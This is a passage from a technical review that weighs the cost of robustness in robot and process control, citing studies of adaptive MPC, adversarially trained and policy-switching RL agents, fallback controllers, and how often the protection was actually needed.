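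In *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control*, Degner, Soloperto and colleagues (2024) compared an adaptive controller with one given the true parameters. In their simulated chemical reactor, two reaction parameters were uncertain by 1.5% in either direction, and the aim was to make as much product as possible. The adaptive controller started with a wrong estimate and began learning at step 200. Its average output then rose from the level of a controller with the same wrong estimate to the level of the one given the true values. When the parameters drifted over 3,000 steps, the adaptive controller performed almost identically to the one given the true values after about 2,500 steps.

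Learning therefore recovered nearly all of the loss caused by the wrong estimate. It didn't recover the output lost to safety margins, because the tube still covered the whole original range of parameters. The informed controller presumably had the same margins, so the comparison doesn't measure that loss.

### Adjusting the adversary during training

In action-robust training, an adversary controls a share of the robot's commands. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) compared shares of 1% and 20%. The 20% share clearly lowered nominal return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while the 1% share left it about the same as in ordinary training.

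With the 20% share, most robots kept more of their return when masses changed. But this comparison divides each policy's return by its own nominal return, which makes slow robots look better than they are.

Their method, A2P, starts the share at 10% and adjusts it during training according to the distance between the robot's action and the adversary's. Under the paper's formula, the share grows when the two actions are closer together than usual and shrinks when they are further apart, but the paper's text describes the reverse.

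In tests on four robots with five seeds each, A2P's training return was close to plain SAC's on most robots, while using a fixed share lowered the return. Across 121 combinations of altered mass and friction per robot, A2P did better than both. It also did better than a version that changed the share at random, so the adjustment itself seems to matter.

These results suggest that the loss from a fixed share was mostly avoidable, but Liu, Kuang and Wang give the comparisons only as plots. They give numbers only for A2P on Hopper, where the best setting scored 3,043 (standard deviation 477) without an attack and 2,621 (standard deviation 806) with falsified sensor readings.

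RaC-Mono, the method from *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, requires that worst-case return not fall during training. On HalfCheetah, it had higher nominal and worst-case returns than WocaR with a smoothness penalty, so WocaR gave up performance there without gaining extra protection. On Walker, both of RaC-Mono's returns were lower than WocaR's, so changing the training rule doesn't always help.

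### Switching among several policies

A robot that is attacked only some of the time could use a fast policy when its sensors are accurate and a safer one when they aren't. Liu and colleagues, who compared the ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR defences on Ant, trained five policies for this purpose.

Each new policy is trained together with an attacker to find an attack under which the new policy beats the best existing one by as much as possible. The aim is a set of non-dominated policies, meaning that each one outperforms any given mixture of the others against at least one attack.

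During deployment, the robot picks one policy at random before each episode. The probability of picking policy i is proportional to

exp(η·Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ adds up the policy's past returns, each divided by the probability of picking it at the time. The division compensates for policies that the robot rarely tries, and η sets how quickly it shifts towards the successful ones.

The table compares this method with WocaR, which uses one policy throughout. PA-AD is the strongest attack in the study:

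| Robot | WocaR, no attack | Switching, no attack | WocaR, PA-AD | Switching, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Returns with and without attacks were higher on all four robots, though the gain without attacks on Hopper is too small to mean much. On HalfCheetah, the method did slightly worse than WocaR under another attack, SA-RL. When PA-AD attacks on Ant switched on and off, the method's average reward over time stayed above that of the older defences.

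Not all of this gain comes from switching. On Walker, at least one of the five policies must have scored about 5,800 or more under attack, and it probably scored at least as much when not attacked. That policy alone would beat WocaR's 4,156. WocaR probably did not find the best robust policy, and the new method's longer training may have helped. Comparing the whole set with its best single policy would show how much switching added.

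The robot also has to find the right policy by trial and error, which took up to 800 episodes. The method guarantees that the robot's average shortfall from the best of the five policies stays below a limit. After 800 episodes, that limit is 20% of the highest possible return, and reducing it to 5% would take about 13,000 episodes. The simulated robots learned faster than guaranteed, but 800 episodes is still too many for a robot that might break when it falls.

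### Adding protection to a finished agent

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds protection when the agent acts, without changing its training. The agent has already learned a model of its surroundings and an estimate of the return from each state. Before every action, a planner uses the model to simulate futures, shifting each predicted state slightly in the direction that lowers the estimated return. It then picks the action that does best in these pessimistic simulations. It stops a simulation early when predictions from several learned models differ, since the predictions are then unreliable.

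The tests altered the torso mass and friction of Hopper, and the damping and gearing of a robot arm called Reacher. With five trained agents per robot, the planner reduced the drop in return in every case. The study plots the returns but doesn't give their numerical values.

On Hopper, an ordinary planner without the pessimistic shifts often added no robustness, so the improvement came from the pessimism. On Reacher, ordinary planning already helped significantly, which suggests that the trained policy fell short of the achievable return. Without the rule for cutting simulations short, the planner performed worse on Reacher than the original agent.

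Nominal return can fall while the planner is on, but switching it off restores the original nominal return exactly, because the agent's networks don't change. The designers increased the size of the shifts until nominal performance collapsed, then adjusted the cutoff to repair it.

Planning is also slow. On Hopper, planning each action took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on powerful graphics processors, even with simulations half as long as in the main tests. Kumar and colleagues' walking policy sends a new command every 0.01 seconds.

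### Is the remaining loss unavoidable?

Most measured losses may be due to poor measurement or poor training. The pendulum and reactor results support this reading, as do several earlier ones. Failed training caused nearly all of the CVaR policy gradient's loss in the Guarded Maze, and Li and colleagues recovered much of the loss from worst-case training by using a different adversary.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that wide randomization has given way to more rigorous identification. That may be overstated, since the humanoid and bicycle robots of 2026 still used randomization. The paper also warns that an accurate simulator doesn't guarantee that training will find a near-optimal policy.

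The other reading is that part of the loss can't be removed. In the betting game, most of the loss came from the risk-averse objective itself, so better training couldn't recover it. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit for switching between policies, using a problem with two states and two actions in which each step is worth at most one point. If an episode has H steps, any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies falls at least a quarter of a point short of the best response to some attack. With ten steps, avoiding that shortfall would take at least 1,024 policies. But the attacker in such constructed problems may be unrealistically strong, and three policies were enough to beat the older defences on the simulated robots.

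The two readings apply to different kinds of uncertainty. A controller can learn a payload or a motor's strength, which stay the same for a while, but it can't learn a random gust in advance. If a hazard is both rare and disastrous, the first encounter may do the damage before the controller can learn from it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which identification narrows the uncertainty and randomization prepares the policy for what remains.

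Some loss can remain even when the unknown is constant, because the controller must act before its first measurement. Suppose the one-state controller is protected against actuator strengths up to 2.5 and learns the true strength from its first push. If it makes that push with the robust gain, its nominal loss falls only from 7.6% to 6.8%, because most of the cost arises in the first step. If it starts with the nominal gain, it loses nothing when the model is right, but its worst-case cost is 2.77 instead of 1.63.

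## How often was the protection needed?

Published experiments rarely show how often protection was needed, because researchers choose the disturbances they test. Doubling a robot's friction in a benchmark shows the effect on performance, but not how often friction doubles in practice. The break-even formula depends on this frequency, and the few available measurements differ widely. A two-armed robot ran with a delay that its nominal model left out, so it probably needed protection against delay all the time. In a simulated underwater vehicle, a fallback controller supplied 88% of the actions, although the ordinary policy alone reached the goal in every trial.

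Fujimoto and colleagues distinguish between tests, in which the experimenter decides when conditions change, and observation of a deployed agent, in which conditions may change at any time or not at all. Only observation can show how often conditions change, but their examples of observation are also simulated. In the Atari games, a program attacks the image whenever a random number exceeds a threshold, so the researchers chose how often the attacks occur as well as the type of attack.

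### Real conditions and tested ranges

Chen and colleagues compared the disturbances in their simulated tests with those on a real robot. They trained a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images to put a battery into a computer mouse. In simulation, they applied eight kinds of disturbance, most at four levels. From hardware logs, they measured a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.020 radians, which correspond to the second level. The mildest level is therefore easier than the measured conditions, and the top two are harder.

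The policy sends 60 commands a second, so the delay lasts about five commands. It probably comes from computing and transmission and, if so, is present in every run. The nominal model, which has no delay, then never applies, and a policy's return on that model is of no use to the robot's owner.

A single operating point doesn't show how far conditions stray from it. At the strongest level, blurred images cut performance to a third of its nominal value, while altered gravity cut it only to 95%. Protection against blur could be valuable if the lens is often smudged, but the owner would need months of image-quality records to know how often that happens.

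Many test ranges come from earlier training recipes rather than from measurements. For a simulated arm that pushes an object, Chen and colleagues adapted a 2018 recipe in which the mass of each link varies from 0.03 to 32 times nominal. The program draws the masses on a logarithmic scale, so only about 6% of draws fall within 20% of nominal. For Hopper, they adapted a recipe used for a real humanoid, in which masses vary only from 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal. Engineers choose such ranges partly because they help a policy transfer, so the width of a range is poor evidence of how much real robots vary. Laikago's training range, for example, included delays far longer than the robot's real one.

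### Designed and observed violation rates

Some methods let the designer choose how often the controller may break a limit. If the observed rate is lower than the chosen one, the protection is greater than intended.

Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004) shows how much a small allowance can save. In their example, a planner fills a container from 200 items whose weights may each be off by 10%. Full protection assumes that every item is as heavy as possible. Bertsimas and Sim instead protect against any Γ of the weights reaching their maximum together, and they bound the probability that the load is still too heavy:

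| Γ | Bound on the probability of overload | Value of the load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful bound | 5,592 | None |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 82 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Accepting a risk of at most 0.57% avoids almost three quarters of the loss from full protection. The 0.57% bound holds for any independent, symmetric errors, even if every weight is either 10% too high or 10% too low. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, a standard inequality puts the risk at Γ = 36.8 below one in 20,000. The planner would then have given up performance for a plan over a hundred times safer than required. If the errors are not independent, for instance because one faulty scale weighed every item, the bound no longer applies and overloads could be far more common.

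Buildings suit this comparison because a room that is slightly too cold for an hour does little harm, and a year has thousands of hours to compare. Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Model Predictive Control and Weather Forecasts for Energy Efficient Building Climate Control*, simulated MPC that allows for weather forecast errors and must keep rooms comfortable with a chosen probability. Their results suggest that it outperforms current practice.

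Logging violations could help save energy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a room must stay above 21 °C for 95% of the time, and the designer expects temperature errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The controller then has to aim 0.82 °C above the limit. If it is 5 °C outside and heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference, this margin raises energy use by about 5%. If the log shows that the room is too cold only 1% of the time, the errors are smaller than expected. A margin of 0.58 °C would then be enough, and would cut the increase in energy use by about 1.5 percentage points.

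Scenario-based MPC, another method used for buildings, tends to be cautious for a different reason. It samples K possible weather futures and finds a plan that stays within the limits in all of them. For convex problems, the average probability of a violation is at most n/(K + 1), where n is the number of values in the plan. With 24 hourly heating settings, lowering this bound to 5% requires 479 futures. The actual rate reaches the bound only if 24 of the sampled futures restrict the plan. In a building, only a few futures with cold spells may restrict it, and the room temperature then breaks its limit less often than the design allows.

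Learned controllers can miss their designed rate in either direction. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, gave two constrained learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. At the end of training, the simulated robots fell this often:

| Robot | Limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.326 |
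| Go1, a four-legged robot | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.377 |

HalfCheetah reached at most a seventh of its limit on falls, perhaps because it seldom falls anyway. On Go1, CPO exceeded the limit 19-fold. These algorithms adjust the policy when falls become too frequent, but training is not guaranteed to find a policy that meets the limit.

Meeting a limit also helps only if the limit applies to the right quantity. Daneshmand and colleagues repeated the test, allowing the robot at most five steps per episode outside a region of safe postures. On Ant, CPO met this limit with 4.2 steps, but the robot still fell at least 11,000 times during training.

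### How often fallback controllers step in

A fallback controller takes over from the ordinary policy when a rule triggers it, so a log can record every takeover. The share of actions that come from the fallback is easy to measure, but it can differ greatly from the share for which the fallback was needed.

In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) combined a learned policy with a simple fallback controller that always reaches the goal eventually. At every step, their program compares a new estimate of future return with a stored one. In the Conservative mode, the learned policy acts only if the new estimate exceeds the stored one by a set amount. Otherwise the fallback acts. Across four simulated tasks and three stages of training, the fallback supplied 69.8% to 99.5% of the actions in this mode.

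They also ran each learned policy alone from the same 100 starting positions. For three of the tasks, the best-trained policies gave these results:

| Task | Trials in which the policy alone missed the goal | Actions from the fallback | Return, policy alone | Return, Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 23% | 88.3% | −341 | −215 |
| CartPole swing-up | 8% | 89.5% | −625 | −665 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0% | 87.9% | −539 | −560 |

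Every trial with the fallback reached the goal. The fallback was about equally active on all three tasks, although the policy alone failed in almost a quarter of trials on one task and in none on another. Its activity is therefore a poor measure of how often the fallback was needed.

Part of the reason is that the rule checks for improvement rather than predicting failure, and the fallback acts whenever there isn't enough. The fallback also takes over permanently once the system reaches or nearly reaches the goal. Even in the most permissive mode, which is meant to rely mostly on the learned policy, the fallback supplied 79.1% of the underwater vehicle's actions. With a less well-trained policy, which reached the goal in only 2% of trials, that share was 5.6%. So most of the 87.9% probably came after the vehicle had arrived, when it needed little protection.

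In a fourth task, a robot collects a moving treasure before driving to its goal. Reducing the fallback's share from 43.9% to 28.3% left the return unchanged at about 34, but only 6% of trials ended at the goal, down from 98%, so many of the removed interventions had clearly been necessary.

An unreliable trigger can make a fallback act more often without making the system less safe. When Malaniya and colleagues added very large errors to the return estimates, the fallback generally acted more often. The underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's return on its own, but the vehicle still reached the goal in every trial.

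A more direct way to test whether an intervention was needed is to withhold it. Daneshmand and colleagues did this with Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. For each trigger setting, they saved 200 states at the moment an unassisted robot crossed the boundary, then let it continue without help. Within about 15 to 20 steps, 88% to 97% had fallen. At most 12% of the interventions would therefore have been unnecessary, at least for the kind of robot they sampled.

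That rate depends on where the boundary lies. Daneshmand and colleagues note that designers usually set it conservatively, so recovery starts far more often than the robot would have fallen without it.

The need for protection can also change over time. On HalfCheetah, the recovery controller cut falls during training from about 3,900 to 15, but by the end it was almost never active, and the robot didn't fall without it. A log from the last stage alone would make the controller look useless. On Go1, the recovery controller still supplied about 5% of the actions at the end, and switching it off lowered the return by 11%.

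Training with a recovery controller can make a policy more dependent on it. On Walker2D, the controller supplied 27% of the actions late in training. When it was removed, the trained policy's return fell from 636 to 260, while a policy trained without the controller had a return of about 860. The protected policy had apparently learned to rely on the controller, so its intervention rate overstates how much help an ordinary policy would need.

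### When the nominal model is wrong every time

Without randomization, the two racing drones and the bicycle robot failed every hardware test. The mismatch was damaging every time, so any protection that made these robots work was worth the loss in nominal performance.

The six failed drone flights are evidence about two drones, though, rather than six independent observations, because a drone whose motors differ from the model differs in the same way on every flight. Laikago is a counterexample because it worked without randomization. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who develop protection have more reason to report robots that need it.

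When the mismatch between a robot and its model is constant, an engineer with one robot can test whether it matters by running the unprotected policy in a safe area. A manufacturer that ships thousands of robots without testing each one needs to know what fraction of them differ from the model. Gusts, slippery patches and sensor faults come and go, so one good test run doesn't rule them out, and the owner has to estimate how often they occur.

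### Two break-even calculations

Malaniya and colleagues' results allow a calculation in which the disturbance is a badly trained policy. On CartPole, the Conservative mode lowers the return of the well-trained policy from −625 to −665, so L is 40. With the worst-trained policy, it raises the return from −1,156 to −753, so G is 403. Then

p* = 40 / (40 + 403) = 9%

The fallback raises the average return if more than about one in eleven deployed policies is as bad as the worst one. For the underwater vehicle, L is 21 and G is 4,676, so the threshold is 0.4%. Both values of L are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so the true thresholds could be zero. The real frequency of such bad policies is hard to guess because an engineer would probably notice one before deploying it.

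A slightly more permissive mode, Guarded, had a higher average return than the well-trained policy alone on all three tasks in the table above, and still reached the goal in every trial. If those gains are real, L is negative and the protection is worth having even if nothing ever goes wrong. A different setting may therefore remove the loss, which is worth checking before asking how often protection is needed.

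For the plant, L is 0.17 hours, the difference between the BASF reactor's nominal batch times with multi-stage MPC (1.84 hours) and with an unprotected controller that has the same objective (about 1.67 hours). If the unprotected controller breaks a limit in a fraction q of batches, protection pays when avoiding a violation saves at least

G = 0.17 × (1 − q) / q hours

| Batches with a violation | Saving needed per violation avoided | In lost batches |
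|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.34 hours | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.5 hours | 0.9 |
| 1% | 17 hours | 10 |
| 0.1% | 170 hours | 102 |

The row with one third comes from the simulations, where standard MPC broke the limits in three of nine cases. The faster controller runs closer to the limits and would probably break them at least as often. At that rate, the slower controller would be justified if each violation lost the plant just over 20 minutes of production. But the one-third figure weights the nine cases equally, and the researchers chose them, so they may not be equally common in practice. If a violation happened in only one batch in a thousand, it would have to lose the plant a week of production to justify the slower controller.

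The frequency of violations also depends on what counts as one. Suppose the heat of reaction is normally distributed across batches, with a standard deviation of 10%. A controller that always runs at the calculated safety limit of 109 °C would exceed it in half of all batches, because half release more heat than the model predicts. It would exceed the limit by more than 1 °C in about 30% of batches, but by more than 5.7 °C, the excess in the simulated cases with 30% more heat, in only 0.13%. The plant's owner therefore needs to know the consequences of each size of violation as well as how often it happens.

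### Can a rare disaster justify protection that looks idle?

Defenders of robust control can reply that protection may be worth having even if it is rarely needed, like a sprinkler system that never goes off. If an overheated reactor would lose a plant 10,000 batches, nearly two years of production, then giving up a tenth of a batch per batch made is worthwhile if overheating would otherwise happen more than once in 100,000 batches.

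The arithmetic is right, but it is very hard to check whether the disaster is that likely. If a plant runs n batches without a disaster, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 batches without a disaster, or almost 60 years at 14 batches a day. All of them would have to run without the protection, which no responsible owner would allow. A short trial is even less informative. If a failure happens once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 95% chance that a trial of 50 episodes will include none, and a forecast based on that trial would then predict no failures.

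The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, since someone can always imagine a worse disaster. It also assumes that the protection does no harm. On Walker2D, a recovery controller that caught 97% of falls in advance tests cut falls during training by about three quarters. Two controllers that caught only 58% and 72% roughly tripled falls compared with having no recovery controller. Protection that rarely activates in normal use gives its owner few chances to discover such a defect.

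Several kinds of data would help to test the claim without waiting for a disaster:

- The owner can record the uncertain quantities themselves, such as the heat released in each batch, the robot's payload or the friction of the floor. A simulator can then replay the logged conditions with the unprotected controller and count how often it would have failed.
- For every intervention, the log should include the exact state in which it started. Engineers can let the ordinary policy continue from that state in simulation, as Daneshmand and colleagues did with Walker2D, and count how many interventions were needless.
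- Near misses are more common than disasters, so their frequency is easier to measure. A reactor that often comes within 1 °C of its limit is probably at greater risk than one that stays 10 °C below it.
- Many plants or robots of the same type can pool their records. A hundred reactors would complete 300,000 batches in about seven months.

Estimates of very rare events would still depend on assumptions about unrecorded conditions. In the reactor example, the chance of 50% more heat than expected is about one in 3.5 million under a normal distribution. It is one in 600 under a distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). A few hundred logged batches might not distinguish between the two, but the disaster is likely enough to plan for only under the heavier-tailed distribution.
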